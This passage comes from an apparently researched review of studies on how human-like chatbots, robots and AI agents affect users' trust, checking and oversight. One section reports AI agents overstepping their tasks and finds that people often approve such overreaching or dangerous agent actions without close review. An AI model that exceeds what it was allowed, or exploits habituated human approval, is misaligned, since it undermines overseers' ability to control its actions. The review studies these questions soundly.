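Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment had only Theta's answers to go on, whereas people at home can check other sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, let them consult any source, and offered a small bonus for accuracy. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer beside each question and got three of the six right. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened.

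Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. The researchers rewrote the neutral answers to make the warm ones, so both chatbots gave the same information. The warm chatbot began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

People were more likely to accept wrong answers from the warm chatbot. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot is estimated to have about a 67% chance with the warm one, though the plausible range is wide, from 52% to 80%. This effect would add to any loss of accuracy caused by training a model to be warm.

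The effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues emphasize, but the estimate for right answers narrowly missed significance and was almost as large, enough to raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 66%. Warmth therefore probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, as the human-like manner did in the earlier worked example. Across all six questions, people who used the warm chatbot were not clearly more or less accurate.

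The experiment does not show that anthropomorphism was responsible, because the researchers asked how warm the chatbot seemed, not whether it seemed to have a mind. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those found the warmth off-putting.

Warmth made no clear difference to whether people checked the answers. Whether they checked depended almost entirely on the person and hardly at all on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. One participant, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, admitted to trusting it "kind of blindly".

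People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude that people brought to the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who had checked and caught several errors might well have ended up trusting the chatbot less. Their strongest predictor of agreement, how difficult participants thought a question was for the chatbot, has the same problem because participants rated it after answering, when they might already have found a source that contradicted the chatbot.

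Checking did not always help either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, but not on the questions for which they consulted those sources most. They may simply have been better at finding things out.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which online sources conflict and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer. When asked which country has the most forest per person, for example, it named French Guiana, a French territory rather than a country. A quick search could easily seem to confirm that answer. Checking should be more useful for questions on which good sources agree.

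The participants may also have been unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Human-like advisers and money

People have more reason to check an answer when they could lose money by following it. If a human-like adviser made its recommendations seem less risky, users might skip a check they needed.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested part of this idea with 1,256 people who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers varied the chatbot's picture (a computer or a person), name (a code number or David) and conversational style, in all eight combinations. Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

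On a seven-point scale, the adviser with all the human-like features seemed only 0.57 points more human than the fully machine-like version. Conversational style accounted for most of this difference, and the name accounted for almost none. No combination of features significantly changed trust. In the six-country study, a more human-like chatbot did not earn more trust either.

Reani and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on how human the adviser seemed to each participant, which they could not assign at random. People who found it more human tended to trust its competence more (correlation 0.39), and especially its goodwill (0.59). People who trusted its competence more thought its recommendation less risky. Reani and colleagues conclude in the abstract that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk through both kinds of trust, but in their own regressions, people who trusted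 the adviser's goodwill more saw slightly more risk.

Overall, people who found the adviser more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier (correlation 0.10). The link was clearest among participants who said they knew about finance. They may have found a chatty adviser unprofessional, but this is only a guess. The researchers did not compare participants' ratings with the investment's actual risk, and nobody invested money, so the results don't show whether participants judged the risk accurately or would have relied on the advice.

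*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people acted differently depending on a chatbot's social role. Over seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest on the chatbot's advice. It talked casually to some students and called them "friend", while it was formal with others and called them "master". A research assistant in a nearby room was actually typing the chatbot's messages from a script.

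Students invested more with the friend-like chatbot than with the servant-like one, and their investments stayed steadier after losses the researchers had arranged in the fourth and sixth rounds. But a servant is also a human role, so the experiment compares two kinds of human-likeness, not a human-like chatbot with a plain one. Investing steadily after two losses in seven rounds may also have been sensible, depending on how much the other five rounds paid.

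### Whether reliance follows reliability

Researchers can test calibration directly by varying how often a system fails and seeing whether people's reliance changes to match. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram. The auction's rules made it best for people to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

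| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Average winnings at the same failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants relied less on a tool that failed more, but they adjusted too little. From the most reliable version to the least reliable, expected winnings fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants also bid well below the expected winnings for the most reliable version, which suggests underreliance. However, they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill, and others because they disliked gambling or the work of writing instructions.

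This experiment also tested whether people expect AI to fail as humans do. A person who can draw a complicated diagram can normally draw a simple one, so someone who judges AI by human standards should find failures on simple diagrams more worrying. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complicated ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants might have judged a chatbot differently, since a tool that draws diagrams has few humanlike features.

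These studies vary in how much they can reveal about misplaced reliance:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Does it measure calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Beliefs and reported trust | No |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | Agreement with right and wrong answers | Yes |
| Yazan and colleagues | Agreement with right and wrong answers, and checking | Yes |
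| Reani and colleagues | Reported trust and perceived risk | No |
| *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* | Money invested on a chatbot's advice | No, only reliance |
| Anthis and colleagues | Bids for a tool with a known failure rate | Yes |

Only Chen and colleagues' second experiment both measured calibration and asked participants about the system's mental capacities. But their analysis relates the capacities participants attributed to the system, Theta, to agreement with all of its answers, without separating right from wrong. It therefore cannot show whether people who saw more of a mind in Theta accepted more of its wrong answers, more of its right ones, or both.

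### Causes that need no anthropomorphism

People can also rely too much on a system they regard as just a machine. In their review of overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues include human-like language among the causes, but several others don't depend on seeing the system as a person. A language model's mistakes appear in the same fluent and often confident prose as its correct answers, so users may take polished writing as a sign of accuracy. Citations and a neat structure can also make an answer look expert. The review mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six nonexistent cases generated by a language model. They could have made that mistake without attributing any human quality to the model, because an invented citation looks just like a real one.

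Explanations can mislead people in the same way. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. Those who used ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but its wrong explanations made them less accurate. People may be more likely to believe a false answer when it comes with a plausible reason.

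Checking also takes effort, and skipping it can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches any error. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user has to check for 40 minutes on average to catch one mistake. If it is right 70% of the time, catching one takes about seven minutes. Few people would spend 40 minutes to avoid a mistake in a pub quiz, but many would to avoid one in a tax return. However, users seldom know how accurate their assistant is. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues also describe, people researching products with a language model tended to accept its first answer even on difficult tasks where its accuracy was low.

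Some of these causes are hard to separate from anthropomorphism. Yazan and colleagues cite evidence that people find information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. This may be because a conversation feels like talking to a knowledgeable person, or just because it is easier to follow.

In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, contradictions in an answer reduced agreement by 23 percentage points, while the companion video changed it by less than one point. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm manner had about the same effect on acceptance of wrong answers as a one-standard-deviation difference in trust. Doubt about the chatbot's ability was associated with a much larger difference. When a question seemed one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, a 50% chance of accepting its wrong answer fell to about 13%. That comparison probably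 exaggerates the importance of doubt, because some participants will have become doubtful only after finding a conflicting source.

On this evidence, visible flaws in an answer affect reliance more than users' ideas about the system's mind do. It is less clear how the effects of confident wording and explanations compare with these, because neither experiment varied them.

### How much similarly fluent assistants differ

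Fluency is a poor guide to an assistant's reliability, because leading models all write well but differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) asks models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and penalizes them for guessing instead of saying that they don't know. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of guesses among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly.

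| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rest from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). All the figures are for models running at high or maximum effort. Google had released Carbon only to selected users at the time of the test.

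A rate of 59% means that a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24, and declines to answer the remaining 16. The second gives wrong answers to 4% of its other 40, or about two. About 72% of the answers users receive from the first model are right, compared with 97% from the second, although both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

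In the earlier worked example, a human-like manner increased users' errors when fewer than about 86% of the assistant's answers were right, and reduced them when more were right. These two models fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the same name, voice and warm tone could make users' decisions worse with one and better with the other. The differences between models may be smaller in everyday use, because most everyday questions are probably easier than the ones in this test and many assistants can search the web.

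A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much, either. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines to answer most of the questions it would get wrong.

Reliability can also change from one release to the next. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Someone who had learned from experience how far to trust the older model would have had to relearn this with the new one, even if the assistant looked and sounded the same.

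## Supervising machines that fail

An experiment with six or eight questions can hardly show how people adjust to an assistant's mistakes over months of use. If the assistant seems human, they might watch it less closely, forgive its errors more readily or blame somebody else for them. There is some evidence that people keep trusting human-like advisers for longer. But people also obey faulty robots that look little like a person, and many users of AI agents approve requests without looking closely, perhaps only out of habit.

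### How fast trust falls

*Almost human* (2016), by de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, reports three experiments in which participants received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The difference was larger when participants faced more uncertainty. The avatar results are more relevant to everyday AI than the human ones, because trusting a person for longer than a computer is not anthropomorphism.

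The differences between the advisers largely disappeared when the researchers added human-like attempts to repair trust. How a machine responds to its mistakes may therefore matter as much as what it looks like. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues found that an AI agent rebuilt trust best after a failure when its apology combined regret with an explanation. An explanation may help the user predict the next fault, but an expression of regret is easy for a developer to add and doesn't make the machine less likely to fail again.

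A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), found little evidence that trust in any of four advisers resisted a decline in accuracy. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw a recommendation, rated their trust in it and then gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally zero. Trust fell as well, though differently for different advisers.

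The original finding is less secure than if the replication had succeeded, but the failure does not decisively refute it. If the replication's 96 words were spread evenly, each adviser had only six at each level of accuracy, so the experiment may have missed a modest difference. Each participant also dealt with all four advisers, and someone who has just watched a computer get worse may expect the same of a robot.

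### When it pays to forgive an error

Even if people do forgive human-like machines for longer, doing so could help or harm those people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user working alone answers 70% of questions correctly, and that an assistant has been right 95% of the time. The assistant then makes a mistake, which could be a rare slip or the result of an update that cut its accuracy to 40%. The table shows how many errors the user should expect over the next 20 questions.

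| | Rare slip (assistant still right 95% of the time) | Lasting fault (assistant now right 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| User stops following the assistant | 6 | 6 |
| User keeps following it | 1 | 12 |

A user cannot tell from a single error which of these has happened. If the user initially put the chance of a lasting fault at 1 in 20, the error raises it to about 39%, because an assistant with the fault makes mistakes 12 times as often as one without it. Carrying on is still slightly better, with 5.3 expected errors over the next 20 questions against 6. A second error in a row raises the chance of a fault to about 88%, and the expected errors from carrying on to nearly 11.

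With these numbers, it is sensible to forgive one mistake but not two in a row. A human-like manner would help users who might otherwise give up after the first mistake, but harm them if they went on to forgive a third and a fourth. In de Visser and colleagues' experiments the advice kept getting worse, so people who still trusted it by the end were probably following advice they should have ignored.

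### Obeying a robot that has just made mistakes

People can also lose trust in a machine and go on doing what it asks. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Participants were supposedly visiting a friend to make lunch, but the friend was out and a robot received them. The robot carried out some participants' choices correctly and moved smoothly, while for others it carried out a choice wrongly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

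The robot then asked participants to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. It also invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and gave them the password.

In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues found that people who had seen the robot malfunction rated it as less trustworthy but were about as willing to comply with its requests as those who had not. Of the 40 participants, 27 poured the juice. Compliance depended more on what the robot asked, including whether the effects could be undone. However, with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 30 percentage points on any one request.

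Participants' explanations suggest that few of them were judging the robot for themselves. In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues report that 26 of the 40 described simply following instructions, and six expressed regret. Eight mentioned being in an experiment, but more may have complied for that reason, because nobody asked about it directly. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. One explained that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately", which expresses trust in the robot's makers rather than in a mind inside it.

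The experiment also compared a working robot with a faulty one, without varying how human-like the robot was. It shows that people may keep obeying a social robot after it makes mistakes, but not that they would have refused a machine that seemed less human.

A better-known experiment suggests that they might not have refused. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and had a robot lead them to a conference room. The robot was brightly coloured and labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Its only obvious human-like features were two white "arms" it used as pointers. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice before finding the right one.

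The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in through. All of them followed it, including those who had just seen it get lost. In further trials, people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

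People can evidently overtrust a machine that doesn't seem human. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure, and its label probably helped. They contrast this with earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

Some volunteers may have followed the robot without knowing there was a better route. Washburn and colleagues note that only about a third noticed the door they had come in through. Volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, a problem that Salem and colleagues think affects most experiments on trust in robots.

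Other studies suggest that authority matters more than appearance. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015) found in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* that about half of people would continue a tedious task at a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. They found no effect from the robot's type of body or apparent autonomy, and suggest that its perceived authority may be more closely related to obedience.

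A human-like face doesn't seem to make false information more persuasive either. In the experiments for the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The robot's appearance didn't affect how far the statement misled people, even when the researcher drew attention to how much they trusted the source.

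In an experiment by Washburn and colleagues, students followed a package delivery robot around a university library. At one stop, only half of them noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and when the robot was more engaging, nobody reported noticing it. If the effect is real, people who supervise an engaging machine may watch the machine and miss what it is doing to its surroundings. But the study had only 26 valid trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

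People also stopped trusting the library robot when its fault was obvious enough. When it bumped into an emergency exit door, all three people who were following it on their own decided it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. Getting lost in a corridor may not have looked like a fault to someone who didn't know the building.

### When a human-like machine disappoints

Human-like design can also make people less forgiving. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz, Hadi and Stephen, 2022) tested this using four experiments and the records of a telecommunications company. Customers who were already angry when they reached a customer service chatbot were less satisfied, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it if the chatbot was human-like, for example if it had a name and an avatar. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. The researchers attribute the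 reaction to people expecting a human-like chatbot to be more effective and then finding that it wasn't.

Disappointment of this kind could bring a user's trust closer to the level the chatbot's reliability justifies, if the human-like design had raised it too far. It could also lower trust too far and lead the user to reject a chatbot that is usually right, and satisfaction ratings cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

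Telling people about a machine's limits may spare them disappointment. *Say what you want, I'm not listening!* describes a home robot that invites people to reflect aloud on their lives but does not process what they say. The researchers told participants this at the start, and most were glad to have been told. One said that higher expectations would probably have affected them, but that they knew the robot would not understand. The study relied on interviews, and nobody used the robot without the explanation, so it can't show how much difference the explanation made.

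The kind of error probably matters too. Salem and colleagues describe earlier research in which people found a humanoid robot more human and more likeable when it sometimes made gestures that did not suit the situation, even though this made it less predictable. An odd gesture does the user no harm, but a chatbot that cannot deal with a complaint has failed at its job, and people may resent that failure even if they find a machine's social blunders endearing.

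There is less evidence about blame. Passengers in the driving simulator blamed the car less for a crash caused by another driver when the car had a name and a voice. This suggests that human-like features make people more lenient, but they may be less lenient when the car itself is at fault.

### Approving what AI agents do

A stuck vacuum is easy to notice, and owners rescued theirs. But an AI agent can delete a file or publish a private document while its user sees only a finished task, so many agents ask for permission before they act. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

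Users can approve 97% of requests without being careless, because most are for safe, routine commands. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to present human review as weak. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Users seem to review more carefully when they have something substantial to judge. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

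People caught more in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who answered ordinary permission requests approved 96 of the 238 actions (about 40%) in which an agent overstepped its task. Those who had first written rules for what the agent could do approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risky actions. The two experiments used different tasks and requests, so they don't establish how often people miss a dangerous action in ordinary work.

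Two other sources show how supervision changes with experience. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* summarizes an analysis that Anthropic published in February 2026, based on millions of interactions with its products. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months in 2025 as they wrote 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects.

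| What the researchers measured | Early on | With more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused | about 17% | about 5%, after 50 or more requests |
| Claude Code sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which Claude Code users interrupted the agent | 5% | 9% |
| Reviews that approved an agent's proposed change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
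| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Most of these changes look like declining vigilance, but experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and intervening when something looked wrong. This could be better supervision than clicking through dozens of requests, provided that they are watching. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action by default. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from users eventually changing that setting.

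Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that users intervene. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They corrected it more often after it had finished a turn, even if they left all the code writing to the agent.

Over the same months, the approval rate for changes written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the code reviewers did not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences, fits the pattern better than a justified rise in trust. Their main reason is that the reviewers who approved more also commented less.

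That reasoning is weaker than it looks because comments on a proposed change often point out problems. Better code would therefore lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers read every line as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Even among the most experienced reviewers, fewer than half of reviews ended in approval.

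A survey suggests that developers who check an AI agent's code carefully do not always check its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Reviewing the code can miss a harmful action, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in it.

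Awareness of the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

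Wu and colleagues found that how much freedom developers gave an agent depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for about 2%. Yazan and colleagues found much the same when people decided whether to check a chatbot's answers. But Wu and colleagues relied on developers' self-reports and discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to developers in general.

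Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who can understand an agent's requests better than most people. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, using posts by users of an agent called OpenClaw. One user asked how to stop the agent requesting permission for things they had already told it to do. Another kept a single rule for the agent's outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human." That user stopped watching each step but kept control of sending, the step that would be hardest to undo.

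*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that two web-browsing agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from Browser Use, give users no way to take part once a task is under way. Users who leave these agents alone may do so because of the product's design rather than misplaced trust.

### Whether seeming human makes a difference

None of these studies of agents examines whether supervision varied with how human the agent seemed or what kind of mind users thought it had. The link between anthropomorphism and everyday oversight of AI agents is therefore untested. Researchers cannot test it by comparing users in the Claude Code records, because every user deals with an agent that has the same human name.

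There are reasons to expect only a small effect. Permission requests are among the least human-like parts of an agent, yet people approve nearly all of them. Repetition and the wish to get on with the work could explain those approvals without any belief about the agent's mind. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, though they had presumably not come to see the agent as more human during the session.

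An agent's manner might still affect whether users decide to stop reading its requests, or how soon they start reading them again after it does something wrong. A company could test this by giving half its users a plain version of an agent and the other half a warm version of the same agent with a name, then comparing how many dangerous requests each group refuses before and after the agent makes a visible mistake.

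## Changing how a system speaks and presents itself

Developers could make an assistant seem less human by replacing its name with a code number, flattening its voice, or removing "I", small talk or talk of feelings from its replies. Experiments suggest that some of these changes make a system seem slightly less human, but few show any effect on trust or reliance. The wording change with the best evidence is to have the system admit doubt, which people often think of as a human trait. This helps more when the system expresses doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong.

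### Removing one cue at a time

In Reani and colleagues' experiment with an investment chatbot, a human conversational style raised ratings of human-likeness by an average of 0.29 points on the seven-point scale, a photograph of a person by 0.20, and the name David by less than 0.01. None of the three had a significant effect on trust. Replacing "David" with a code number would probably change very little. The conversational style combined friendly wording and small talk with details such as dots that appeared while the chatbot was "thinking", so it is unclear which of these mattered.

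*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's voice affects behaviour as well as opinions. Its 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice. The AI spoke either in an expressive voice, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm" (German for "um"), or in a low, slow, flat one. Participants heard a marked difference between the voices. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed, and the voice had no significant effect in either case.

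This fits the idea that hearing a voice can raise trust even if a more human-sounding voice adds nothing. But the hesitations in the expressive voice may have hidden an effect of sounding more human. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite evidence that listeners use pauses and speed to judge how confident a speaker is, so the expressive voice may have sounded both friendlier and less certain. The researchers also did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so we can't tell from the experiment whether participants relied on the AI too much.

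Removing claims of inner experience would probably have more effect on what users believe. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) found that people's judgments of whether an AI was conscious depended significantly on whether its text appeared to reflect on its own thinking. But changing these beliefs may not change how much users rely on the AI. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious were no more likely to take its advice.

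The table combines these results with those from earlier sections.

| Cue | Makes the system seem more human? | Raises trust? | Raises reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human name | No, when tested alone | No | Not tested alone |
| Photograph of a person | Slightly | No | Not tested alone |
| Voice as well as text | Yes | Answers seem more accurate | Not tested |
| Human-sounding instead of mechanical voice | Yes | No clear effect | No clear effect |
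| The word "I" | No clear effect | In one context only | No clear effect |
| Apparent feelings or self-reflection | Yes | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Friendly tone and small talk | Slightly to moderately | Mixed results | More wrong answers accepted in one experiment |

Almost all of these experiments gave people an unfamiliar system with or without the cue. Removing a cue from an assistant someone has used for years could have different effects, since users sometimes grieve when a company changes an AI companion's personality.

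### Making text less human-like

Deleting "I" may make little difference because so much else in a reply can seem human. For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to mark anything that seemed human-like in language models' replies and to rewrite the replies to seem less human-like. Two people saw each of the 700 replies, and at least one of the two found something human-like in about 80% of them.

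The researchers compiled 28 types of change from these rewrites and 20 earlier papers, and 13 of the types appeared only in the participants' rewrites. Participants deleted "I think", apologies, offers of help and questions about the user's opinions. They replaced "we" with "people" or "humans" where "we" seemed to include the AI among humans, and changed "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input."

Some of the changes would make replies less useful. Participants removed advice and extra detail because a thorough answer suggested to them that the system had been thinking. They also corrected mistakes, which they saw as a human trait. Other edits left humanlike claims in place. One reply included the claim that the model had been a teenager from 2008 to 2012, and a participant changed "teenager" to "AI", which still gave the model an invented past.

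Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten replies changed anyone's trust or reliance. Of the 11 earlier papers they found that proposed changes to a system's text, only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human. The 28 changes are therefore ideas for experiments.

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) gives examples of the same answer in different tones. Asked for the capital of Malawi, a very human-like system might reply, "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." The plain version is "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe." This leaves out "Happy to help!" and the word "I", but it also leaves out the doubt, which the user needs to know about unless the system is almost certain to be right.

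Participants in the rewriting study faced the same problem. They thought that expressions of uncertainty, and even the phrase "Confidence: 100%", made a system seem able to think about whether it was right. They removed expressions of doubt from some replies and added them to others, often to make the text more accurate.

### Measuring and reducing human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said", and how likely it is to follow "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. "Hello!" scores above zero because people say it more often than things do, while computer code scores below zero. The scores matched human judgments reasonably well, but they are based on only the first 300 characters of a text, so they mostly reflect how a reply opens.

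The researchers applied HumT to five large datasets in which people had chosen between replies to the same prompt. In all five, the preferred replies were slightly less human-like. The gap was largest, at about 4%, in a dataset with many questions about values and controversial subjects. For greetings, however, people seemed, if anything, to prefer more human-like replies.

This appears to conflict with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey, in which most participants wanted a more humanlike system in future. But the paired replies often came from different models, and the more humanlike reply was sometimes worse. In one pair, a user asked how to make code run asynchronously. One model cheerfully offered to help, while the other listed ways to do it. In another pair, a model claimed to be 30 when asked its age. People who rejected these replies may not have objected to a friendly tone.

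Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky then trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. Its replies became less human-like. When people compared its replies to 500 prompts with the original model's, they preferred the new replies for 40% of the prompts and the original ones for 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some liked the original replies for being friendly or engaging, while others found the new ones more direct or disliked an AI implying that it was sorry.

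The trained model also beat the original overall on RewardBench, a test of whether a model favours the better of two answers. It improved on reasoning and safety but got worse on ordinary chat. Neither change is strong evidence about its abilities, because the test partly rewards style. In one set of mathematics problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model can score well just by favouring answers without "I". The chat questions favour friendly openings such as "Sure, I can help with that!"

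Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's experiment provides better evidence that a plain tone need not reduce accuracy, since models trained to be cold did about as well as the originals or better. But neither team tested whether users became better at spotting errors.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

How certain an answer sounds can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on a model's answers to trivia questions. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". All three phrases use "I", so the difference came from how much confidence they expressed.

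Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of doubt with and without the word "I". They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For one of these three groups, the answers expressed no doubt. For another, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

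| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Human-likeness of the system (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 | – |

People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it significantly less often and answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw no doubt. Doubt phrased impersonally had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two groups that saw doubt did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that using "I" makes the warning work better.

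Comparing answers seen by the same people gives a different result. In the impersonal group, participants agreed with 85% of the answers that expressed no doubt and 71% of those that expressed doubt. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 80% to 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

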